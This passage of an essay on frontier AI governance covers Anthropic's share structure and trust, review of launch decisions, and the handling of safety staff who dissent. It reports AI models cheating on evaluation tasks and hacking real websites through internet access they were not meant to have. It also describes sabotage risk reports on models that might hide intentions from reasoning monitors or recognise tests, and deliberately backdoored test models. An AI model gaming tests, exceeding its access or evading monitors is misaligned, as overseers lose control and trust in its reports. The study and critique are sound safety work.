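| F | One share, held by the seven co-founders' company, Founder LLC | No | 50.1 per cent on general matters |
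| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If Anthropic issues more Class A shares, the weight of the single Class F share rises to keep it at 50.1 per cent. The co-founders' power therefore doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Going by figures in Financial Express, they hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, roughly an eighth of the company. Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each could give away 98 per cent of his or her shares and keep a say over the controlling vote.

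Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so four of the seven can normally direct the Class F share. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can't do it alone. If no majority agrees, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportion as those of the public Class A holders, for example 60 to 40 in favour of a proposal. This gives outside investors influence over that vote that they otherwise lack.

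The arrangement can outlast most of the founders. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the Class F share begins to lapse only after there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. Anthropic then waits another 450 days before cancelling it. While exactly three remain, two of them can direct 50.1 per cent of the votes on most questions.

Anthropic justified this in its filing by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", The Straits Times reported. It also warned that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

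### Choosing seven directors

Anthropic created the trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described it as five financially disinterested people who would choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. The trust chose one of five directors in late 2023 and now elects four of seven. The trustees own no Anthropic stock, so a profitable launch doesn't make them richer, whereas the OpenAI Foundation owns shares in the company it oversees.

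The trust can't fill the fourth of those seats alone. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust elects three directors by itself and that other stockholders, led by the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. If they do, each side has three seats and a veto over the seventh.

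A Nasdaq exemption allows the founders to control the nominating committee, which limits the trust's power. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have independent directors handle nominations, but it exempts "controlled" companies, and Anthropic counts as one because the trust elects most of its board. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee.

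According to DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, Jesse Fried told reporters that changes made before the listing had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how Anthropic is governed. He may be right as long as the two sides get along, but the seventh seat matters when they don't.

When Anthropic filed its S-1, the trust had four trustees and one vacant seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the American government on national security. Anthropic lists AI safety among the expertise the trust should have, but none of the four made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust a good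 governance body rather than an AI safety body. Good general judgment may be enough for choosing directors, but it would be less adequate for deciding safety questions such as whether finding a stray password counts as hacking.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but KSL's account of the filing doesn't mention such a power for this one. If Narasimhan and Liddell thought a model was too dangerous, they would presumably need two more directors to agree before the board could overrule management.

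### Who can override the trust?

The trust must agree with the nominating committee on the seventh director, but a supermajority of stockholders poses a much larger threat because it can end the trust and remove the directors the trust appointed. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch". *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes John Morley and his co-authors, who designed the trust, calling this power "a kind of failsafe" that safeguards stockholders' interests.

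The trust's protection depends heavily on how large a supermajority stockholders need to change it without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* sets out the rules that applied before the listing. Until November 2025, one way to do this required, among other things, a majority of the founders' voting common stock. The requirements then rose to at least 75 per cent of the founders' voting common stock by one route and 85 per cent of all voting power by the other, according to Longterm Wiki. These rules predate the Class F share, so the present thresholds may differ.

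If an 85 per cent rule applied to votes as Anthropic now divides them, outside investors could not end the trust on their own, because Class A holders have at most 49.9 per cent. The founders could end it with another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70 per cent of the Class A votes. This illustration is broadly consistent with Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E votes, which cover only limited matters, may exist partly for this purpose.

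The founders would then have the most influence over whether the trust survives, even though part of its purpose is to choose directors who will supervise them. As long as the founders support the trust, hostile investors probably can't remove it. If the founders turned against it, they would need allies to remove it, but many of those allies could be their own employees.

The trust will probably outlast the founders' control unless someone ends it. The Class T share has no expiry date, and the trust keeps its board seats after the Class F share lapses. Ordinary shareholders will then elect the other directors. The board will also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a buyer to replace the directors quickly.

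### L4 before Anthropic's board

Now suppose that Larkfield has Anthropic's structure. The chief executive and the officer who must also approve releases have both agreed to launch L4. The head of safety testing persuades a director to bring the matter to the board. The trust chose three of the directors, stockholders chose three, and they chose one jointly.

If the joint director sides with the trust's three directors, the board stops the launch of L4 by four votes to three. If he sides with the stockholders' three, the launch goes ahead by the same margin. The trustees can't prevent it, because the only three directors they can replace already voted the way the trustees wanted.

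The trustees can change the result only if one of their own three directors votes against their wishes. If she votes for the launch and the joint director votes against it, the trustees could turn a defeat into a four-to-three victory by replacing her, but they would have to do so before L4 launched. Their new director might spend most of the eleven days learning what the test measured. The threat of replacement is more useful over several years, because a director who wants to keep her seat has to consider how the trustees will judge her record.

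The seventh seat could also become vacant, and the trust and the founders might fail to agree on a successor. If the remaining directors then split three to three, the motion to stop L4 would fail and management's approval would stand. If launching L4 instead required the board's consent, a tied vote would delay it.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop one release? | The chief executive, a majority of the PBC's board, or the SSC | The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, or a majority of the board |
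| Who can replace directors? | The foundation can replace all of the PBC's | The trust can replace three; stockholders led by the founders can replace three; the trust and the nominating committee must agree on one |
| Who can remove the guardians? | Only the foundation's own directors, unless a court or state official intervenes | The trustees' powers end if a supermajority of stockholders votes to end them |
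| Who is likely to last longest? | The foundation | The trust, if stockholders let it survive |

OpenAI's guardians have more power than Anthropic's over board seats and releases, but Anthropic's are more independent of the company's management and finances. A company could combine that power and independence by giving a release veto to people who hold no shares and don't sit on the operating company's board.

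### Ben & Jerry's and the danger of doing too much

Critics usually worry that guardians will do too little. Guardians have no financial incentive to pursue the mission, and founders, investors and employees with shares all press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but argue that guardians may also do too much, because nobody can hold them to account and they may misjudge what will serve their mission.

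Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker that the consumer-goods company Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override it to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their conflicts privately for about twenty years. In July 2021, despite Unilever's objections, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract because they considered sales there inconsistent with the mission. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several American states followed. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth.

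The directors also failed to achieve their own goal. In 2022, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and Israeli-controlled territories. Three years later, Unilever spun off its ice-cream businesses. Fried and Reiter call the danger of hurting both investors and the mission "Ben & Jerry's risk".

They see the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Altman, which nearly wiped out its investors. Several researchers who cared about safety later left to found competing companies, so the dismissal may have made OpenAI less safe. They think the 2025 recapitalisation did little to reduce this risk, because investors still cannot remove the foundation's directors. Anthropic's trustees know that stockholders can remove them, which should discourage them from acting rashly.

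Two disasters are little evidence for a general rule, and OpenAI fits the pattern less well than Ben & Jerry's. Fried and Reiter name Mira Murati among the safety-minded people who left, but she testified that her complaints about Altman concerned management. In its review, WilmerHale attributed his dismissal to lost trust, not to concerns about product safety. If so, the directors didn't remove Altman to make OpenAI's models safer, though they may still have made that harder to do.

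Fried and Reiter may also underestimate how much the SSC's power changes the risk at OpenAI. Ben & Jerry's directors and OpenAI's board both made sweeping public decisions that the other side could not accept. A committee that can hold back one model for ten weeks can oppose management without threatening the whole company. That threat returns if the committee blocks models repeatedly, or if the foundation starts replacing PBC directors who disagree with it.

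The kill switch lets stockholders remove reckless trustees, but they could use it just as easily against trustees who were right. Suppose the trust's directors delayed a model for a year because they had found strong evidence that it was dangerous, and the share price halved. The investors who lost most would have a strong reason to end the trust, and so would many employees. Trustees who foresaw this might choose more accommodating directors.

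### Could Anthropic have its own 2023?

Within days of Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's lawyers and investors began asking whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, told worried investors and clients that it could not. A spokesperson gave TheWrap the narrower assurance that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust itself could not remove any employee.

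But four directors acting together could dismiss Amodei, as four OpenAI directors dismissed Altman. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought the same thing could happen there. TheWrap expected the structure to make Anthropic more stable than OpenAI, though not immune.

Anthropic's founders have better defences than Altman had. A board majority against Amodei would need the seventh director, whose appointment requires the nominating committee's consent. It would also face six other founders who have stayed together since leaving OpenAI and who could seek support for ending the trust. These defences would probably make the board slower to act against him, which would help if the directors were about to repeat OpenAI's mistakes but would be harmful if they had good evidence that the chief executive was hiding something dangerous.

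Partners can exert pressure without votes. Amazon and Google each owned Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, mostly without voting rights. They also supply it with computing power, as Microsoft did for OpenAI in 2023. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering. The share sales bring this to about $237 billion, roughly a quarter of the commitments. Only $70 billion is due in the first year, so Anthropic can easily afford to delay a new model by several weeks. A delay of several years would be much harder to afford, because Anthropic would have to keep making payments without the new model's profits.

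Anthropic warned investors before they bought shares that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even at the expense of near-term shareholder value, NDTV Profit reports. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at the company, told DT Next that Anthropic would choose safety over making money. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe and would stay under human control, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

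These statements make it harder for investors to claim later that Anthropic misled them, and they give its directors some defense for a costly decision. But they rely mainly on managers' good intentions, and checks are supposed to work without those. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the political scientist Sarah Kreps says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic's six-week training delay, announced eleven days after the listing, was a mild version of that test, and the chief executive chose it. Nobody outside the company has yet seen the trust's directors stop something the founders wanted to do.

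OpenAI may face similar pressure soon. It did not plan to list its shares until 2027, according to *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* in Hürriyet Daily News. A listing would bring in many new shareholders who can't vote out the foundation's directors. Fried and Reiter would expect some of them to regret it.

### Google DeepMind has no guardians

Google DeepMind is part of Google and has no foundation or trust above it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary Delaware corporation, not a PBC. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. They resemble Anthropic's founders in that respect, but no independent body chooses most of Alphabet's directors.

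If Google DeepMind had built L4, the dispute over its launch would go up through Google's managers to Alphabet's chief executive, and to its directors if they chose to hear it. This arrangement avoids Ben & Jerry's risk because nobody has a separate mission to defend against the shareholders. Alphabet also earns most of its money from other products, so it could probably delay a model more easily than a company that sells little else. Its directors could justify a delay as protecting the business from lawsuits or a damaged reputation. But if the directors and founders wanted to launch L4, nobody else inside the company would have the legal power to stop them.

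## How can a company be made to argue against itself, and does it help?

A committee that can veto a launch will rarely do so if it hears only the case for launching, so somebody has to prepare the opposing case. A company can organise that work in several ways, and Anthropic provides the best-documented example. Its critics found real faults in the company's arguments about Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, though METR, the outside reviewer, eventually agreed that both models posed little risk of catastrophe.

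### Four ways to organise an argument

The simplest way is to appoint a *devil's advocate*. Larkfield's chief executive would pick an employee to read the product team's proposal for L4, list its weakest assumptions and present the criticisms at the launch meeting. The employee wouldn't have to suggest anything better. The product team would defend or revise its proposal, and the chief executive would decide.

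With *opposed teams*, which researchers call dialectical inquiry, Larkfield would ask one team to plan the launch and list the plan's assumptions, for example that few real networks contain stray passwords. Another team would assume the opposite and write a rival plan, perhaps a limited release followed by ten weeks of work on safeguards. The teams would debate until they agreed which assumptions to keep, then build a recommendation on those.

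A *red team* attacks a system, or an argument about its safety, as an enemy would. If Larkfield claims that its monitoring software would catch L4 within minutes, the red team tries to get L4 past the software, and a single success refutes the claim.

A *minority opinion* is a written dissent from people who were overruled. If five of seven safety reviewers approve L4, the other two write down their reasons and send them, with the logs and the majority's report, to the board's safety committee. No manager may edit the opinion.

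| Device | Who appoints the critics | What they may see | Who must answer them | Who rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | The executive making the decision | The proposal and its supporting documents | The proposal's authors | The same executive |
| Opposed teams | An executive above both teams | The same evidence for each team | The other team | That executive |
| Red team | The head of safety or security | The system itself, and ideally its logs | Whoever made the claim under attack | Whoever approves the safety argument |
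| Minority opinion | Nobody, because the critics choose themselves | Whatever their ordinary jobs let them see | Management, if the directors ask | The board or its committee |

A company can strengthen any of these simple versions. People who write a minority opinion don't depend on an executive to choose them, but they may lack the evidence they need, and directors may hear from them only days before a launch.

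### The review of Claude Opus 4

In its *sabotage risk reports*, Anthropic assesses whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe by taking harmful actions on their own. For example, a model might tamper with the results of safety research or copy itself to computers outside the company. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic published two critical reviews alongside the report.

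Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for holes in the work of the employees who test the company's models and build safeguards. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader called it a "second line of defense". Its role is only to advise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The team also builds models that misbehave on purpose, such as one that inserted security flaws into code when the prompt indicated that it was the following year. These models let the company test its safety arguments against known dangers.

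The other review came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR saw the unredacted report and could question Anthropic's staff. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process. Anthropic sent METR a draft of the report on 20 August and a draft of the internal team's review shortly afterwards. METR then gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. After reading the answers, METR asked for more detail on five subjects. It also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched, but had managed only one interview by the time it finished.

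Bowman and his colleagues argued that Opus 4 would have to plan any complicated sabotage in the text where it reasons before acting, and that monitoring software could catch it there. METR's main objection was that a simple bad motive might never appear in that text, because training could teach the model to act on it "instinctively". METR also doubted that the model's good behaviour in tests was strong evidence, because it might recognise a test without writing that down.

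Another objection was that Anthropic hadn't explained how complicated an act of sabotage would need to be. The company relied partly on Opus 4's tendency to make mistakes in long tasks. That tendency is much less reassuring if poisoning a future model's training data takes two steps rather than fifty.

The most valuable discovery came from the checklist. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions could learn to leave them out while still acting on them. Anthropic (2025) blamed "internal miscommunications" that became clear only when METR asked questions. It revised the report and said the exchange had sped up changes to how it trained newer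 models.

According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the stress-testing team had access to the same information as the report's writers. The stress testers seem to have missed the problem anyway. Employees may be more willing than outsiders to assume that a colleague has already checked something. If so, a company needs both internal and external critics.

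An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three and nine. The drop suggests that Anthropic took the criticism seriously, though it doesn't exactly measure how much the company fixed, since some of the final issues were new and the company had resolved others in conversation.

By writing for critics, the authors also learned things that no critic had told them. Bowman said the work took about six months and involved talking to hundreds of people, mostly to establish who would notice a misbehaving model and how quickly they would respond. In the process, the authors found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe they were examining.

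A weakness of the arrangement was that the authors decided for themselves which criticisms to accept. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviewers, but wrote that they didn't endorse every concern and preferred publishing to waiting for consensus. This was reasonable for a pilot on which no decision depended, but it would be less reasonable if the authors wanted to launch the model.

The reviews also came too late to affect the launch. Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May and published the report on 28 October.

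### Opus 4.6 and the five who changed their minds

Anthropic moved faster with its next sabotage report. It shared a draft about Claude Opus 4.6 with METR on 11 February 2026, answered more than two dozen questions, received METR's draft review on 25 February and returned a revised report on 3 March. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones because of the revision. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see which objections it dropped.

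METR still had two major disagreements. It thought the tests of Opus 4.6's behaviour might have missed serious problems, partly because the model could recognise artificial scenarios and partly because it had misbehaved elsewhere. METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it hadn't looked for cheating in exactly the same way for both models.

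The other disagreement was over whether Anthropic had shown any limit to what the model could do. To argue in its *Sabotage Risk Report* that Opus 4.6 couldn't carry out ambitious sabotage, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

This was true only of their final answers. Three of the 16 had originally said that it was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after someone followed up with them. METR pointed out that the follow-up might have pressured them.

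The five may simply have misunderstood what "replace" meant, and a conversation might have cleared this up. But if Anthropic followed up only with people who gave the worrying answer, it could correct mistakes in only one direction. Any of the other 11 who had misunderstood the question would still count as a no. The company could have avoided this by asking all 16 to reconsider, preferably in writing and without telling them what their colleagues had said. It could also have reported the original answers next to the final ones.

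In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR raised a similar concern about another document, citing its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It added that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

Good critics should also be willing to change their minds, as METR did after Anthropic privately told it that an experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated Opus 4.6's ability to carry out covert sabotage. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

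METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. However, it wrote that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence doesn't exist before a launch, so METR's endorsement would have been weaker if Anthropic had needed it to decide whether to release the model.

### When the critic is an AI

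Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report from August 2026 covers several kinds of danger, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to demand an outside review. The Risk Report does include a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

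An AI critic can read 186 pages in minutes, has no career to protect, and can raise serious objections. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Claude shared his worry that Anthropic's tests may become less informative as the company learns how to do well on them. But Claude probably shares some weaknesses with the models it is assessing, and it can't be a neutral judge of whether models like itself hide their intentions. For important checks, METR recommended using several different AI models and having people verify the results. Larkfield could have a rival's model review L4, if it could do so without revealing secrets.

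thezvi also complains that at several points the company concedes a version of his objection and then keeps its conclusion. This can happen with any critic, human or not, if the authors only have to acknowledge an objection. He lists grading pressure on models' written reasoning among the report's disclosures too. METR's questions had exposed that problem a year earlier, so finding a fault once may not be enough to keep it fixed.

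Critics who mainly read arguments can also miss problems that nobody has written up. According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation at Anthropic, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. A stress-tester who read the whole safety argument but none of the logs would have had little chance of finding this.

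The reports include some unfavorable statements about Anthropic's own models and safeguards. In its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said that it needed to make faster progress on safeguards. But nobody has seen what happens when the stress-testers or METR reject a report's main conclusion. METR has a category for issues serious enough to make it reject the conclusion, but didn't use it for Opus 4 or Opus 4.6.

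### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Comparable work at the other two companies is harder to see. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it asked OpenAI about a similar checklist of assumptions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on launches but has no published duty to oppose them. Google DeepMind has let outsiders criticise one of its safety cases.

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a critique by its own employees alongside a safety argument. In October 2025 Bowman and colleagues knew of no other frontier developer that had published a complete safety argument about a model's own misbehaviour. Both companies may have equally tough critics who work in private. If so, their boards may benefit, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone answers the criticism.

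Red-teaming may spread more easily because a company can invite it without publishing its whole case. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes findings from a red-teaming collaboration that a member of Anthropic's staff proposed. METR hopes to do similar work with other companies.

### What the experiments found

Researchers were testing organised disagreement long before anyone proposed it for AI companies. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, had groups of MBA students work on a business problem. Some groups used a devil's advocate, some used opposed teams and some discussed the problem until they reached consensus. Both kinds of organised conflict led to better recommendations and better assumptions than consensus did. Opposed teams were best at bringing assumptions into the open. But members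 of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to work together again.

*Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) combined the results of many such experiments. It usually compared these methods with giving a decision-maker a single expert recommendation and no organised criticism. The evidence of improvement was clearer for a devil's advocate than for opposed teams. Larkfield might therefore appoint a critic of the launch plan before paying for an entire rival plan.

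Sincerity seems to matter as well. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared sincere dissenters with people assigned to disagree with their group. The sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking, even when the devil's advocate was known to believe what she was arguing. The assignment itself may therefore weaken the effect, by letting listeners tell themselves that she is only doing her job. A related experiment by Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think up more arguments for the view they already held.

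Groups whose members all start with the same preference tend to look for information that supports it. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, studied this bias among 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. They similarly found that including someone who really preferred another option reduced the bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

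More arguing isn't always better. *Task versus Relationship Conflict* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) combined studies of how much teams argue and how well they perform. Teams with more personal conflict performed worse, with a correlation of −0.22. Surprisingly, the correlation for disputes about the work itself was almost the same, at −0.23. These relationships are modest, with each type of conflict accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in performance. Members' satisfaction had a stronger negative correlation with conflict, at −0.32 for disputes about work and −0.54 for personal ones.

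*The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (de Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012), a larger analysis covering 116 studies and 8,880 groups, was more encouraging. It found no strong negative link between disputes about the work and performance. The link was more favourable in top management teams, in studies that measured financial results or the quality of decisions, and where disputes about the work were less likely to come with personal conflict. A later synthesis by O'Neill, Allen and Hastings (2013) likewise found that such disputes were less harmful, and could be helpful, in teams whose job was to make decisions.

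De Wit and colleagues also found that conflict over who should do what was consistently associated with worse results. At Larkfield, arguing about whether finding a stray password is a real skill could improve the decision on L4, but arguing about who classifies the model probably won't.

### From a classroom to a launch

The experiments differ from a decision about L4 in important ways. Participants usually work on a problem for a few hours, with the relevant facts in front of them. They own no shares whose value depends on their answer, and nobody can fire them for giving it. At a frontier AI company, critics have to find the facts before they can argue about them, and the people who have those facts may want the launch to go ahead.

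Some of these experiments, including the one by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, tested people other than students. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) repeated the comparison with managers and found that both kinds of organised conflict again beat consensus. Practice also helped groups work faster and made members like the methods more. But a few practice sessions can't show how well the methods work after five years, when everyone knows in advance what the critic will say.

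Studies of real teams cover people who work together for long periods, but they mostly record correlations, so they usually can't show whether arguing makes teams perform badly or poor performance makes them argue. Most of these teams also had no formal critic, so the results are better evidence about ordinary disagreement than about anything a company might set up.

High stakes could change the results in either direction. People may examine the evidence more carefully when a mistake could kill someone, but they may also defend a plan more stubbornly after spending a billion dollars on it. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

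They also measure the average quality of decisions, whereas an AI company most needs to avoid rare disasters. Suppose Larkfield launches ten models a year, one in twenty launches is dangerous, and its current process catches 60 per cent of the dangerous ones. It will miss one every five years on average. If better critics raise the catch rate to 80 per cent, that will halve to one every ten years, but Larkfield could wait decades before its own record showed any difference.

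The experimental evidence therefore justifies trying organised dissent, though it is weak evidence that dissent would stop a dangerous launch. It is more useful as a guide to how dissent should be organised. Critics should believe what they argue, discussion should focus on the evidence, and who makes the decision should not be in dispute.

### A standing opposition for Larkfield

One workable design would give Larkfield a permanent office of ten people who argue against its riskiest plans. The numbers below are starting points.

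| Feature | Rule |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Make the strongest honest case against starting or continuing a major training run, using a new model internally, releasing it, or loosening the safety framework |
| Budget | The board's safety committee sets it two years ahead, including enough computing power to run any decisive test ten times as often as the company did |
| Access | All logs, raw results and drafts, and private interviews with any employee the office chooses |
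| Tenure | The head serves one five-year term, and only the safety committee can appoint or dismiss her; other members serve three years and then have a guaranteed job elsewhere in the company |
| Deadlines | The office has ten working days to respond to a complete proposal, management has five to reply, and the committee has five to rule |
| Route to the board | The office sends its case to the safety committee unedited, with management's reply and any member's separate opinion |

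The office would grade its objections on METR's scale of minor, significant and critical. Management would have to answer every significant or critical objection by changing the plan, providing evidence that the objection is wrong, or stating that it accepts the risk. A named executive would sign each answer. This would prevent Larkfield from conceding a point and then ignoring it.

The chief executive would still decide unless there was a critical objection, in which case the plan would need the safety committee's consent. The office itself would have no veto.

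Missing a deadline should disadvantage the side that misses it. If management replied three days late, the launch would move back three days, and if the office was late, the committee could rule without considering its case.

A training run already under way couldn't wait twenty working days. A critical objection would pause it at the next checkpoint until the committee ruled, which it would have to do within three days. If a billion-dollar run lasts a hundred days, a three-day pause costs up to $30 million. Larkfield might therefore limit the office to two such pauses per run unless the committee agreed to more.

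Because the mandate calls for an honest case, members would have to disclose evidence that helps the other side, and the office could report that it had found no serious objection. Executives would soon stop listening to an office that had to object every time. Members should also say which objections they personally believe and, where possible, choose which proposals they work on. The findings of Nemeth and colleagues suggest that these measures would only partly overcome the disadvantage of an assigned role, so any other employee should be able to attach a minority opinion of up to two pages.

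Larkfield should keep its outside reviewers separate from the office at first. METR received the internal team's draft review near the start of its work on Opus 4, which could have drawn its attention to the same problems and away from others. If outsiders write down their own concerns before reading the office's, the two groups are less likely to make the same mistakes.

The design would mainly have started the dispute over L4 earlier. The office would have begun work six weeks ago, when Larkfield's engineers first asked to use the model. It could have run the break-in test 200 times in three weeks and finished 32 days before the planned launch, leaving just enough time for twenty working days of argument.

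Suppose the 200 runs gave the same two success rates as the original twenty, depending on whether the stray password counts. Nobody could then blame the disagreement on too little testing. The committee would have to decide whether finding forgotten passwords is part of the danger, and the office could spend the remaining time checking how common such passwords are in real networks.

Ten people at $1.5 million each would cost $15 million a year, or 1.5 per cent of the cost of that billion-dollar training run. The computing power could cost much more, particularly if a decisive test takes days to run. A smaller company might need to share an office with other companies or limit the office's work to the company's most capable models.

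Larkfield could test whether the office works by hiding faults in some of the safety arguments it reviews. The board's committee would know about the faults and remove them before anyone relied on the documents. If the office caught 14 of 20, its true catch rate would probably lie between about 46 and 88 per cent. That estimate is imprecise but far more informative than waiting for a disaster. The faults would have to be subtle, such as a password left in a log file. METR criticised Anthropic for taking too much comfort from exercises in which its auditors caught deliberately misbehaving models, because the misbehaviour was broad and easy to trigger.

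The office would still need a committee willing to rule against management and members willing to make enemies. An engineer who will need work from a product manager in three years has a reason to criticize that manager's launch less harshly today. Guaranteeing the engineer a job at the same pay weakens that reason, but the product managers will still remember which launches she opposed.

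## What happens to safety staff who disagree?

An employee who thinks her company is about to do something dangerous can argue with her managers, use a formal reporting channel, approach a director, tell a regulator, speak publicly or resign. The later options generally require more personal sacrifice, and they can also leave her less able to help. A researcher who resigns, for example, can no longer read new test logs.

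| Choice | What it may cost her | What protects her |
|---|---|---|
| Argue with managers | Goodwill, promotion, sometimes the job | Mostly the company's culture |
| Use a formal channel | Time, and the risk that colleagues guess who reported | Anonymity and a promise not to retaliate |
| Approach a director | The trust of the executives she went around | Whatever the director is willing to do |
| Tell a regulator | Legal fees, and her reputation in a small industry | A statute, if her report meets its terms |
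| Speak publicly | Dismissal, or a lawsuit over secrets | Public sympathy and very little law |
| Resign | Salary, unvested shares and access to evidence | Freedom to speak, unless a contract limits it |

Suppose Larkfield's head of safety testing will receive $3 million in shares only if she stays. She thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of being fired if she tells a director about the stray password, so her expected loss from speaking is $300,000. If the director delays L4, the delay will benefit strangers whose networks L4 would have broken into, but her own shares may fall in value. She may care enough about those strangers to speak anyway, but a company shouldn't count on having someone like her in every dispute.

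### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which researched how to control future AI systems more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and within days OpenAI closed the team and moved its work into other research groups. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted them among eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left. They didn't all leave for the same reason. Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time. Two of the team's researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, were reportedly dismissed over alleged leaks.

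Aschenbrenner disputes the allegation. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also claims that OpenAI used the leak as a pretext for firing him after he took security concerns to the board, and thezvi finds this claim credible. If he is right, raising concerns with the board can be as risky as speaking publicly.

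Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. To keep nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, he would have had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He refused. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law had offered him little protection.

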